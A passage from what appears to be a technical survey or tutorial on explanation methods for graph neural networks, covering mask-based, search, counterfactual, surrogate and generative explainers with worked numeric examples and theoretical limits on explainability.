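GNNExplainer can learn a second mask for node features. Setting a feature to zero would not reveal its importance if its value was already zero, a limitation that input times gradient shares. GNNExplainer therefore replaces masked features with values drawn from the data.

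The loss rewards only sufficiency, since it does not measure how the prediction changes when the explanation is removed from the graph. With the size penalty, it therefore favours the incomplete explanation in the earlier example of two nitro groups.

### Soft and hard masks

GNNExplainer's mask is soft, meaning that each entry can take any value between 0 and 1, while a hard mask contains only zeros and ones. Gradient descent needs a soft mask because an entry that can only be 0 or 1 has no useful gradient.

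Soft masks create graphs with fractional edges, which did not occur in the training data. The "introduced evidence" problem is that these fractions can themselves affect the prediction. Suppose part of a network responds to an edge with mask value m as follows:

```
response(m) = ReLU(m) − 2·ReLU(m − 0.5)
```

The response is zero whether the edge is present or absent, but 0.5 when the edge is half present. If a higher response favours the predicted class, the optimiser will settle on a mask value of m = 0.5. The explainer then gives a moderate score to an edge whose removal would change nothing.

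Turning the soft mask into a subgraph can also change the network's output. Suppose the final mask for nitromethane assigns 0.6 to each nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.4 to the carbon–nitrogen bond. The simplified network outputs 6.3 on this masked graph. A cutoff of 0.5 leaves only the nitro group, on which the network outputs 10. GNNExplainer scores the masked graph during its search but does not run the network again to check the subgraph the user receives.

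The entropy penalty narrows both gaps but doesn't close them. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) adds that people find soft masks harder to interpret than a plain selection. Hard masks avoid fractional edges, but, as with the fidelity scores, a graph with pieces missing may still be unlike the training data. Finding a hard mask also requires either a search without ordinary gradients or a smooth approximation of the hard choices.

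### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer solves a new optimisation problem for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead train one small network, PGExplainer, to produce edge masks for many graphs. Its input is the pair of final vectors that the trained GNN computes for an edge's two endpoints. When the task is to classify a node v, the vector of v is a third input, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another:

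```
graph classification:  ω(i,j) = MLP( z_i, z_j )
node classification:   ω(i,j) = MLP( z_i, z_j, z_v )
```

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network with a few layers, and z_i is the final vector of node i. The probability of keeping the edge is σ(ω(i,j)), so a score ω(i,j) of 2 gives a probability of 0.88.

Training requires sampling subgraphs from these probabilities and testing them on the GNN. A coin flip has no gradient, so the small network could not learn from the result. Luo and colleagues replace the coin flip with a smooth formula that takes its randomness from outside:

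```
e(i,j) = σ( ( log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω(i,j) ) / τ ),   with ε drawn uniformly between 0 and 1
```

Once ε is drawn, the edge's weight e(i,j) is a smooth function of ω, and the gradient can pass from the GNN's output through the sampled edge to the small network. The temperature τ controls how close the samples come to 0 or 1. For an edge with ω = 2, two draws of ε give these weights:

| ε | τ = 5 | τ = 2 | τ = 0.1 |
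|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Low temperatures give nearly hard masks but make training difficult. Luo and colleagues lowered τ from 5 to 2 during training and found these relatively high values worked well. At τ = 2, about 91% of the samples for this edge fall between 0.1 and 0.9. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues describe PGExplainer's masks as approximately discrete and say they largely alleviate the introduced-evidence problem. That holds at low temperatures, but hardly at those Luo and colleagues used. Funke and colleagues classify the masks as soft.

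The training loss is the cross-entropy between the GNN's original output and its output on the sampled graphs, summed over the training graphs, plus size and entropy penalties like GNNExplainer's. After 30 passes over the training set, the small network can score the edges of a new graph without further optimisation.

Sharing one network also forces PGExplainer to give the same score to any two edges whose endpoints have the same final vectors. If a molecule has two nitro groups in symmetrical positions, PGExplainer scores both equally, whereas GNNExplainer can highlight only one. The drawbacks are that PGExplainer cannot score edges differently when their vectors match, and that its explanation of one graph depends on which other graphs were in the training set.

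### GraphMask

An edge may carry useful information in the first round of message passing and none in the second. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer give it a single score for the whole network. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask, which puts a gate on every message in every layer:

```
z(u,v,k) = g( h(u, k−1), h(v, k−1), m(u,v,k) )
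new message = z(u,v,k) × m(u,v,k) + ( 1 − z(u,v,k) ) × b(k)
```

Here m(u,v,k) is the message from node u to node v in layer k, and g is a small network that determines whether to keep it. If the gate is open (z = 1), the message passes through, and if it is closed (z = 0), GraphMask replaces the message with b(k), a single vector it learns for each layer. GraphMask replaces messages instead of deleting them to keep the number of inputs to each node the same, because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when only a few remain. However, b(k) is also an input that the GNN never received in training.

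Training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the change in the GNN's output within a tolerance β:

```
minimise the number of gates with z ≠ 0,  subject to  D( original output, masked output ) ≤ β
```

D measures the difference between the outputs. Like PGExplainer, GraphMask samples its gates from a smooth formula, but its version (the Hard Concrete distribution) can produce exact zeros. Exact zeros matter because even a gate of 0.01 lets through some information, which later layers could amplify.

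Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed GraphMask to avoid what they call hindsight bias. An explainer that optimises a mask for one graph can use the model's prediction to find a small subgraph that gives the same prediction, even if the model reached it differently on the full graph. GraphMask sets its gates by a rule learned from many graphs. Each gate also uses only information available at its own layer, so it cannot depend on the final prediction.

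They demonstrated the bias with a counting task. Each graph was a star of 6 to 12 coloured edges around a central node, and a one-layer GNN had to decide whether one given colour was more common than another. The trained network got every example right, which required counting all edges of both colours, so a faithful explanation should contain all of those edges and no others.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
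|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient subset | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask optimised separately for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |

Precision is the share of marked edges that the network used, and recall is the share of used edges that the method marked. GNNExplainer marked no irrelevant edges but missed five out of six relevant ones, because it looks for the smallest subgraph that is sufficient for the answer, which can leave out edges that the network used. A single edge of the first colour is enough for the answer "yes", since one is more than zero, and an empty graph is enough for "no". The exhaustive search failed in the same way, so a better optimiser would not have helped GNNExplainer.

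The same pattern appeared in a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of people and places across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues optimised the gates separately for each example, only 0.4% of the retained edges were in the bottom layer, and GNNExplainer gave that layer 4.3% of its total score. Yet removing the bottom layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer.

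### SubgraphX and the Shapley value

The highest-scoring edges in a mask may be scattered across the graph. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* that connected subgraphs are easier to understand, and their method, SubgraphX, searches only among these.

The search forms a tree with the whole graph at its root. Each branch removes one node and its edges, and if the graph falls apart, only the largest piece survives. A path ends when the subgraph is small enough. Since the full tree is too large to explore, SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. From each subgraph, it takes the removal a with the highest value of:

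```
Q(a) + λ × R(a) × √(total visits to all removals here) / ( 1 + visits to a )
```

R(a) is the score of the subgraph left by the removal, and Q(a) is the average score of the final subgraphs reached through a so far. The second term shrinks as a is visited more often, so early iterations try many branches and later ones return to the best. After 20 iterations, SubgraphX reports the final subgraph with the highest score.

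The score R is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players. If v(S) is what a group of players S earns, player i receives:

```
φ(i) = sum over groups S without i of  [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

There are n players, and |S| is the size of the group. The weights make φ(i) equal to the average amount that player i adds when the players join one at a time in a random order.

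Suppose a earns 0.2 alone, b earns 0.5 alone, both together earn 0.9, and an empty group earns nothing. If a joins first, it adds 0.2. If it joins second, it adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The same calculation for b gives 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7:

```
φ(a) = (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3
φ(b) = (0.5 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.6
```

The values add up to 0.9. Together the players earn 0.2 more than the sum of what they earn alone, and each receives half of that surplus. The Shapley value is the only rule that always distributes the full amount, treats interchangeable players equally, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when the payoffs of two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their values in the two games.

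SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value in a game where the subgraph is one player, each remaining node is another, and the value v of a set of players is the probability that the network gives to the predicted class. The score therefore measures what the subgraph adds to many different sets of other nodes, not only its effect alone. Each candidate defines a different set of players, so the Shapley value's fairness guarantees apply within one candidate's game but not to comparisons between candidates.

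The exact formula requires evaluating every possible group of players. Yuan and colleagues treat only nodes within L steps of the candidate as players, where L is the number of GNN layers, and average over 100 randomly sampled groups. They leave a node out by setting its features to zero but keeping its edges, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure. For example, a left-out carbon atom loses its atom type but keeps its bonds.

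### ZORRO

Setting the features outside an explanation to zero can make the explanation appear sufficient by accident. Funke and colleagues give the example of a model that adds up one feature from each of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the total is at least zero. When every feature is set to zero, the total is zero, so the model predicts class 1 and an empty explanation passes the test.

Their method, ZORRO, fills the gaps with random values instead. It selects a set of nodes and a set of features, keeps the selected features of the selected nodes, and replaces everything else with values drawn from the dataset. The score, named RDT-Fidelity after rate-distortion theory, is the share of random fillings that leave the predicted class unchanged:

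```
RDT-Fidelity(S) = average over random fillings Z of [ 1 if prediction(S kept, Z elsewhere) = original prediction, else 0 ]
```

In the four-node example, suppose two nodes in the explanation have features that add up to 1, and that any feature is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3. The prediction stays the same in 30 of the 36 combinations for the other two nodes, so the score is 0.83. An empty explanation still scores 0.76, because random totals are usually positive. RDT-Fidelity scores should therefore be compared with the score of an empty explanation, which Funke and colleagues include in their experiments.

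ZORRO builds its hard mask greedily:

1. Score every node with all features kept, and every feature with all nodes kept.
2. Start with the node or feature that scores highest.
3. Try adding each of the 10 highest-ranked remaining nodes and each of the 10 highest-ranked remaining features, and keep the best addition.
4. Stop when the score reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.85 or 0.98.

A greedy search can miss parts of the input that help only in combination. ZORRO can repeat its search after setting aside the parts already selected. This often reveals several separate explanations for one prediction, whereas a search for a single smallest subgraph would return only one.

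The choice of filling affects the results. Funke and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on a GCN that classifies papers in the citation network Cora. Its explanations preserved the predicted class in 89% of cases when everything outside the explanation was set to zero, but in only 71% when it was set to random values. Random values can also produce unrealistic inputs. ZORRO draws each feature separately, so a filled-in atom in a molecule could be marked as both carbon and oxygen.

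### Counterfactual methods

CF-GNNExplainer reverses the question. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, look for the fewest edge deletions that change a node's predicted class. The loss has two parts:

```
loss = L_pred + β × (number of deleted edges)
```

L_pred decreases as the probability of the original class falls, and is set to zero once the prediction has changed. Like GNNExplainer, the method adjusts real numbers by gradient descent. But in every round it also converts them into a hard mask, keeping each edge whose value after the sigmoid is at least 0.5, and runs the original network on the result. It stores the smallest deletion that has flipped the prediction so far, and returns it after 500 rounds. Any counterfactual it returns has therefore changed the prediction on a graph where each edge is either kept or removed entirely, and the user does not have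 to choose how many edges to delete.

Lucic and colleagues report that CF-GNNExplainer failed to find a counterfactual for 21%, 7% and 39% of nodes on three artificial tasks. Deleting edges at random flipped the prediction for every node, so the method had missed counterfactuals that existed. But the random deletions were much larger, averaging 503 edges on the third task, compared with 2.4 in CF-GNNExplainer's successful cases.

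Attackers trying to fool a network also look for small changes that flip its prediction. Lucic and colleagues say that explanations differ from attacks partly in intent, and they checked that their deletions fell inside the structures that determine the label. A deletion outside those structures would look like an attack, but it would still show how the network behaves.

A later method, RCExplainer, models the regions of the GNN's vector space that correspond to each decision and uses them to find edges whose removal changes the prediction, according to *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022). *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) describes RCExplainer as more robust to input noise than CF-GNNExplainer.

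A counterfactual can be very different from a sufficient subgraph. If the earlier network that predicts "mutagenic" whenever it finds a complete nitro group is given a molecule with two such groups, the smallest sufficient subgraph consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of one group. The smallest counterfactual deletes one nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group, because both groups must be broken to change the prediction. It therefore shows that both groups matter, although it doesn't contain all of either group.

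CF², the method introduced in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, looks for a subgraph that passes both tests. It minimises:

```
size of the masks + λ × [ α × L_f + (1 − α) × L_c ]

L_f = ReLU( 0.5 + p(runner-up | S alone) − p(original | S alone) )
L_c = ReLU( 0.5 + p(original | G without S) − p(runner-up | G without S) )
```

The runner-up is the most probable class other than the original prediction. L_f is zero when the original class leads by at least 0.5 on the explanation alone, and L_c is zero when the runner-up leads by at least 0.5 on the rest of the graph. If a two-class network gives the original class 0.85 on the explanation and 0.30 on the rest, L_f is zero and L_c is 0.1, so L_c still pushes the optimiser to enlarge or change the explanation. The weight α balances the two losses, and the experiments used 0.6.

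On a filtered version of MUTAG, in which nitro groups attached to carbon rings determine the label, the difference between the objectives was large:

| Method | Removal changes the prediction | Explanation alone preserves it | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 15 (preset) |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100.0% | 15.0 |

CF² has an advantage here because it optimises these two properties. The other two methods' scores also reflect their objectives, and CF-GNNExplainer's 7.5% confirms that a good counterfactual is usually a poor sufficient explanation.

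An explanation can pass both tests and still be incomplete. In the molecule with two nitro groups, three of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds are enough to pass, because keeping one whole group preserves the prediction, and removing that group along with one bond of the other flips the prediction. The size penalty in CF² favors leaving out the fourth bond, even though the network responds to both groups in the same way.

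### What each method costs

The table compares the methods by how many times each one runs the GNN, which does not depend on hardware. The counts use the settings in the original experiments. Methods that need gradients also make a backward pass, which the table does not count separately.

| Method | Mask | Preparation | Runs of the GNN for one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Soft | None | 100–300 |
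| PGExplainer | Soft, sampled | 30 passes over a training set, with one or more sampled graphs for each example | 1, to obtain the node vectors |
| GraphMask | Nearly hard, one per layer | Training on a dataset | 2, one original and one masked |
| SubgraphX | Hard selection of nodes | None | 200 per candidate subgraph, with up to 12 candidates per step |
| ZORRO | Hard | None | 100 for every node and feature, then up to 2,000 per addition |
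| CF-GNNExplainer | Hard, adjusted through soft values | None | Up to 1,000: two in each of 500 rounds |
| CF² | Soft, then cut at 0.5 | None | 2 per optimisation step |

The search methods require by far the most computation. Reducing a 25-node molecule to 15 nodes takes SubgraphX up to 10 steps, or 24,000 runs for one path through the tree. Twenty iterations could require 480,000 runs, although paths overlap and the program can reuse stored scores. The computation ZORRO requires depends heavily on the number of features. Papers in the citation network CiteSeer have 3,703 features each, so the initial ranking alone takes more than 370,000 runs.

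On molecules with about 25 atoms, Yuan and colleagues measured 78 seconds per explanation for SubgraphX, 16 seconds for GNNExplainer and, after 362 seconds of training, 0.02 seconds for PGExplainer. Including training, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer for 23 or more molecules. SubgraphX scored 0.55 on Fid+, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for the other two, but its search rewards subgraphs whose absence lowers the predicted probability, which is close to what Fid+ measures. Funke and colleagues could run SubgraphX only on their small artificial dataset because it took too long on the others.

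## Surrogate and generative methods

Perturbation methods rerun the GNN while they search for a subgraph or an edit. Surrogate methods train a simpler model on such runs and explain that model instead. Generative methods construct a graph, which in some methods is not tied to any particular input.

### Explaining a simpler model

The idea comes from LIME, an explainer that fits a linear model to a network's outputs around one input. Yuan and colleagues point out in their survey that this approach assumes the network behaves more simply near one input than it does overall.

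The neuron from the section on gradients, f = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 − 1), shows what can go wrong. Suppose an explainer switches each of the two neighbours on or off and fits a linear model that must match the output when both are off and when both are on. The best such model has weights of 0.5 and 1.5:

| Neighbours switched on | Neuron's output | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0 | 0.5 |
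| Only the second | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The surrogate is off by 0.5 in the two middle rows. No linear model matches all four rows, so this error comes from the surrogate's linear form. The weights also depend on which samples the explainer uses. The neuron is exactly linear when both features are close to 1, so if the explainer varies them only slightly around that value, the fit returns weights of 1 and 2. The fit can also add error if it uses too few samples or stops at a poor solution.

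### GraphSVX

The weights 0.5 and 1.5 are also the Shapley values of the two neighbours, meaning the average amount each adds when they join in a random order. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) applies the same kind of fit to a node's whole neighbourhood, switching the target node's features and the surrounding nodes on and off. It replaces a switched-off feature with its average value in the dataset and removes the edges of a switched-off node. If this disconnects a distant node that is still on, GraphSVX restores a shortest path to it and gives the nodes along the path average features.

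The linear fit weights each sample by:

```
weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]
```

M is the total number of features and nodes, s is the number switched on, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s of them. For M = 4, the weights are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 for s = 1, 2 and 3. They are infinite for s = 0 and s = M, which forces the surrogate to match the GNN in those two cases.

A linear model fitted to all combinations recovers the Shapley values of this on/off game, even if it mispredicts individual combinations. However, the usual Shapley value for a prediction averages the output over the possible values of an absent feature, while GraphSVX runs the GNN once on the average value. Duval and Malliaros prove that the two agree when the features are independent and the GNN is linear. They can differ if the GNN is nonlinear. For example, if x is equally often 0 and 2, ReLU(x −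 1) is 0.5 on average, but it is 0 at the average x of 1.

GraphSVX also reduces the number of combinations it samples from. Ten nodes and ten features can be switched on or off in about a million combinations. GraphSVX varies the features with every node off, then the nodes with every feature on, which leaves about 2,000. It therefore never tests a graph that keeps a neighbour but lacks a feature. Duval and Malliaros report that the explanations were identical in practice.

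### GraphLIME

GraphLIME explains which features mattered when a GNN classified a node, such as the words in a paper's abstract. Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, use no artificial inputs. Their samples are the real nodes within N steps of the target, together with the GNN's prediction for each. A feature gets a high weight if nodes with similar values of it tend to get similar predictions:

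```
minimise  ½ × ‖ L − sum over features k of β_k × K_k ‖²  +  ρ × sum of β_k,   with every β_k ≥ 0
```

K_k is a table of how similar each pair of nodes is on feature k, and L is the corresponding table for the predictions, both centred and rescaled. The penalty ρ pushes most of the weights β_k to zero. This technique, called HSIC Lasso, can detect nonlinear relationships that a linear fit would miss. Toyokuni and Yamada (2023) note in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* that its optimisation problem is also convex, so a solver can find the global optimum.

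The samples are a more likely source of error, because GraphLIME never alters a feature to see how the prediction changes. If every paper near the target contains the word "neural", that word shows no variation and gets no weight, even if the GNN relies on it. A word the GNN ignores can get a high weight because it tends to appear alongside one the GNN uses. If two words always appear together, the objective depends only on the sum of their weights, so the weights cannot show which one the GNN uses. Samples are also scarce, since papers in Cora have 1,433 features each but only about four citation links on average.

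GraphLIME does not score nodes or edges. Toyokuni and Yamada extend it to nodes, and *QGraphLIME* (2025) adapts the approach to quantum GNNs.

### PGM-Explainer

To capture interactions between nodes, *PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each. In one example, the explanation gives the predicted class a probability of 47.2% with no information about the node's neighbourhood, and 65.8% given the state of one particular neighbour.

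For graph classification, the procedure is:

1. Pick nodes at random and replace their features with the average over all nodes.
2. Run the GNN and record which nodes changed and whether the prediction changed significantly.
3. Repeat this many times. Vu and Thai used 400 to 4,000 samples, depending on the dataset.
4. Keep the nodes that a statistical test links to changes in the prediction.
5. Search for the Bayesian network with the highest score:

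```
score = log-likelihood of the n samples − (log n / 2) × number of parameters
```

The first step creates unrealistic inputs. In nitromethane, for example, the average atom is a quarter carbon, a quarter nitrogen and half oxygen. The second step discards the size of the change.

The fourth step can discard nodes that matter only in combination. Suppose a GNN's prediction depends on whether two nodes have the same features, and they do. Replacing one node's features breaks the match, but replacing both leaves them equal. If the explainer replaces each with a probability of one half, the prediction changes in half of the samples whether or not the first node was replaced, and the same holds for the second. The test therefore detects no dependence between either node and the prediction, although the two nodes together determine it.

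Vu and Thai prove that their selection keeps every relevant variable, but the proof assumes that some Bayesian network represents exactly the independences in the data (a "perfect map"). No such network exists in this example. Their guarantee for the fifth step holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity, and the search they use, hill climbing, can stop at a local optimum.

In an evaluation of PGM-Explainer, ten people rated how important the highlighted regions were to the GNN's predictions for 48 images of handwritten digits. PGM-Explainer scored much higher than two other explainers. The raters could not see the GNN's computation, so their ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible rather than faithful.

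### RelEx

*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) uses a GNN as its surrogate. It samples connected subgraphs by starting at the target node and following each edge with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.5, a node three steps away along a single path appears in one sample in eight, so the surrogate learns least about distant nodes. RelEx trains the surrogate, a GCN, on the original model's outputs for these subgraphs, then learns an edge mask on it, much as GNNExplainer does on the original network.

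Yuan and colleagues consider RelEx's surrogate unnecessary, since a perturbation method could work on the original GNN directly. That objection applies only if the user has access to gradients, and Zhang and colleagues designed RelEx for models that provide none, including models built from hand-written logical rules. Yuan and colleagues also object that the explanation rests on two approximations, the surrogate and the mask. This is harder to answer, because the surrogate is no easier to interpret than the network it replaces. One version of RelEx also uses a soft mask, which gives the surrogate fractional edges even though it trained only on whole ones.

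RelEx can learn several different masks for one prediction, so that users can choose the one that makes most sense in their domain. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations but adds no evidence that they are faithful to the model, because RelEx optimises every mask only against the surrogate.

### DnX and FastDnX

The surrogates so far each cover one prediction. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, train one linear model to imitate the GNN on every node:

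```
class probabilities = softmax( Ã^L × X × Θ )
```

Here X is the feature matrix, and Ã is a rescaled adjacency matrix in which every node also has an edge to itself. L is the number of rounds of message passing, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and Θ contains the only learned weights. Training, called distillation, took less than 33 seconds on each of eight datasets.

In a linear model, a node's class scores are a sum of contributions from the nodes around it. FastDnX scores each of these nodes by how well its contribution lines up with the total:

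```
score(j) = c_j · (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_n)
```

Suppose three nodes contribute (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the scores of two classes. Each node's score is the dot product of its contribution with the total, (3, 1), so the nodes get 6, 3 and 1. The third node's score is positive even though it only supports the class the model did not predict. DnX, the slower version, optimizes the node weights to best preserve the surrogate's output. This problem is convex, so errors are more likely to come from the surrogate's linear form and its training data, a single unaltered graph, than from the optimization.

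Pereira and colleagues prove a bound on how far such an explanation can be from the GNN. Write Φ for the GNN, Ψ for the surrogate, G for the graph around a node and E for the same graph with the explanation's weights applied. The core of the argument is the triangle inequality:

```
‖Φ(G) − Φ(E)‖  ≤  ‖Φ(G) − Ψ(G)‖ + ‖Ψ(G) − Ψ(E)‖ + ‖Ψ(E) − Φ(E)‖
```

The middle term measures how well the explanation describes the surrogate, and the other two measure how far the surrogate is from the GNN. If each of the other two is at most α, they add at most 2α. With a middle term of 0.05 and an α of 0.1, the explanation could change the GNN's output by as much as 0.25.

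The same inequality applies to any surrogate. Even an explanation that describes the surrogate perfectly can misdescribe the GNN unless the two models agree on both the original graph and the altered one. DnX trains its surrogate only on the original graph, where the surrogate predicted the same class as a GCN for 86.6% to 99.9% of nodes. These figures don't measure agreement on altered graphs.

The lowest figure was for BA-Community, an artificial dataset with small patterns attached to a random graph. The surrogate misclassified many of the pattern nodes, but FastDnX's explanations still contained 95.4% of the expected nodes. Pereira and colleagues explain that the surrogate could still tell pattern nodes from the rest, which was enough for this test. They then ranked nodes by the entries of Ã³, without running the GNN or a surrogate. On all six artificial datasets, this ranking beat every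 explainer they had tested on the GCN. High scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate matches the GNN.

### XGNN and GNNInterpreter

Model-level generators do not start from a prediction. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, look for the graph that gets the highest probability for a chosen class c:

```
G* = the graph G that maximises P( f(G) = c )
```

For images, researchers solve this kind of problem by adjusting the pixels with gradients. An adjacency matrix contains only zeros and ones, so XGNN uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its actions. For molecules, it can start from a single carbon atom. At each step, a second GNN adds an edge, either between two existing atoms or to a new one. *PAGE* (2022), which proposed another model-level explainer, writes the reward as:

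```
reward = class probability of the new graph
         + λ1 × average score of several possible completions
         + λ2 × score for obeying the rules
```

The user supplies the rules. For molecules, one rule is that no atom may have more bonds than its valency allows. If the GNN gives its highest probability to an impossible molecule, the rules steer XGNN away from it. A chemically sensible result therefore partly reflects the rules, not only the GNN.

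Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, need neither hand-written rules nor a second neural network. GNNInterpreter learns a probability for every possible edge and for every node type, using the same smooth sampling formula as PGExplainer. It maximises the average over sampled graphs of:

```
class score + μ × cosine similarity( vector of the graph, average vector of the class )
```

The class score is the GNN's output before it becomes a probability. The second term compares the GNN's vector for the generated graph with its average vector for the training graphs in the class, which is meant to keep the generated graph close to real data. GNNInterpreter usually takes less than a minute per class. *GIN-Graph* (2025) proposes a different generator to overcome GNNInterpreter's limitations, along with rules and a score for selecting valid graphs.

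### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic examples by training on real examples that have had noise added. In *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, Das and Heindorf (2026) use diffusion for graphs with several types of node, such as authors, papers and conferences. Their method, DiGNNExplainer, first trains a graph generator on small pieces of the dataset, and separate generators for the node features. It then produces 1,536 candidate graphs, typically with 10 to 15 nodes each. It discards any with links between node types that cannot be linked in the data, runs the GNN on the rest, and returns the highest-scoring graph for each class.

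The generator produces realistic graphs without input from the explained GNN, which only ranks them. The result is the highest-scoring of these graphs, so the search is unlikely to find any unrealistic graph that the GNN would score higher.

Das and Heindorf evaluate explanations by the GNN's class probability and by the share of expected structures they contain. On the film dataset IMDB, a different generator, a variational autoencoder, produced graphs with an average probability of 0.999 but only 36% of the expected structures. DiGNNExplainer's own graphs for MUTAG scored 1.0 and 42.5% on the same two measures. Das and Heindorf call the second measure "ground-truth faithfulness", but it is closer to plausibility because it compares the explanation with the dataset rather than with the GNN's computation.

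### Generators for single predictions

Other generators produce a subgraph of a given input. According to *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning*, RG-Explainer uses reinforcement learning and starts from the target node or, when explaining a whole graph, from a node picked by a small network. Gem treats explanation as a causal learning problem and trains a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds a graph, to explain new graphs. D4Explainer uses diffusion and can explain single graphs or whole classes.

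These generators can explain new graphs quickly, but training one may require example explanations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) create these examples in *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* by removing one edge at a time and recording how much the GNN's output changes. They treat the edges with the largest effects as the "real" explanation, then train a generator to imitate such explanations and a second network to distinguish the imitations from the originals.

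This procedure fails for the earlier network that predicts "mutagenic" whenever it finds at least one nitro group. In a molecule with two such groups, removing any single bond leaves at least one group intact, so every edge gets a score of zero. Li and colleagues also found that imitation alone gave unsatisfactory fidelity, so they added a term to the generator's loss that measures fidelity to the GNN.

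### One graph for a whole class

A model-level explanation can save the work of checking many individual explanations, but the graph with the highest score may not resemble any graph the network is used on. For example, the simplified network that reads only the oxygen place gives a higher output for every oxygen added, so a generator would attach as many as its size limit and rules allow. Wang and Shen warn that such a maximum may lie outside the training distribution and reveal little about how the GNN handles real data.

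Rules, similarity terms and diffusion models all keep the generated graph closer to the data, but they make it harder to tell which parts of the graph reflect the GNN. How tightly to constrain the graph depends on the purpose. An unrealistic graph that maximizes the network's output is useful to someone looking for inputs the network might misclassify, but much less useful to a chemist who wants to know why it flags ordinary molecules.

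A class can also have several unrelated triggers. Suppose a GNN predicts "mutagenic" if a molecule contains either a nitro group or an amino group (NH2). A generated graph with a nitro group would be a correct example, but it would not explain the prediction for a molecule that has an amino group but no nitro group.

GNNInterpreter has particular trouble with such classes because it treats edges as independent. Suppose each trigger consists of three edges and a user wants half of the sampled graphs to show one trigger and half the other. Each edge then needs a probability of one half, but each trigger would be complete in only one graph in eight. The optimiser can get a higher score by always including all three edges of one trigger.

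The similarity term can also favour a graph that mixes triggers. If graphs with the first trigger have the vector (1, 0), graphs with the second have (0, 1), and the class has equal numbers of each, the average is (0.5, 0.5). Each kind of real graph has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to this average, but a graph with both triggers and the vector (1, 1) has a similarity of 1, even if no such graph exists in the data.

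Das and Heindorf's method returns one graph per class by default. It can return several of the highest-scoring graphs, but this helps only if they differ, and they may all contain the same trigger.

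## Theoretical arguments that a fitted explanation can misstate the computation

Better searches and more samples would remove many of the errors that fitted explainers make, but Rudin argues that some error would remain no matter how good the explainer became.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats an explanation as a separate model that should replicate most of a black box's behaviour, and concludes that "explanations must be wrong" because they can't match the black box on every input. If one did, people could use it instead of the black box, which would have been interpretable all along.

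Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version. Here f is the model, g is the explanation, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function:

```
if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x
```

The constant c depends only on the programming language. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g).

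K(f) measures the complexity of the function, not the number of weights, so the theorem allows a large network to have a short, correct explanation. For example, if a network with a million weights predicts "mutagenic" exactly when a molecule contains a nitro group, that rule describes all its predictions correctly. The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model, which might occur on an impossible molecule. Rao also shows that an explanation of a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate there.

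Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the trade-off. They require a completely faithful explanation to be a text from which a program can compute the model's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as desired. Up to small terms, they prove:

```
expected log-perplexity of the model + length of the explanation
    ≥ average Kolmogorov complexity of the correct output, given the input
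```

Perplexity is low when the model gives the correct outputs high probability. If those outputs are complex, a good model needs a long explanation, perhaps too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explainers should cover only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Their bound matters for models that generate text or images, but very little for a GNN that classifies one molecule at a time, because a yes-or-no label takes about one bit to specify and even a very short explanation satisfies the inequality.

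### Matching predictions with different reasons

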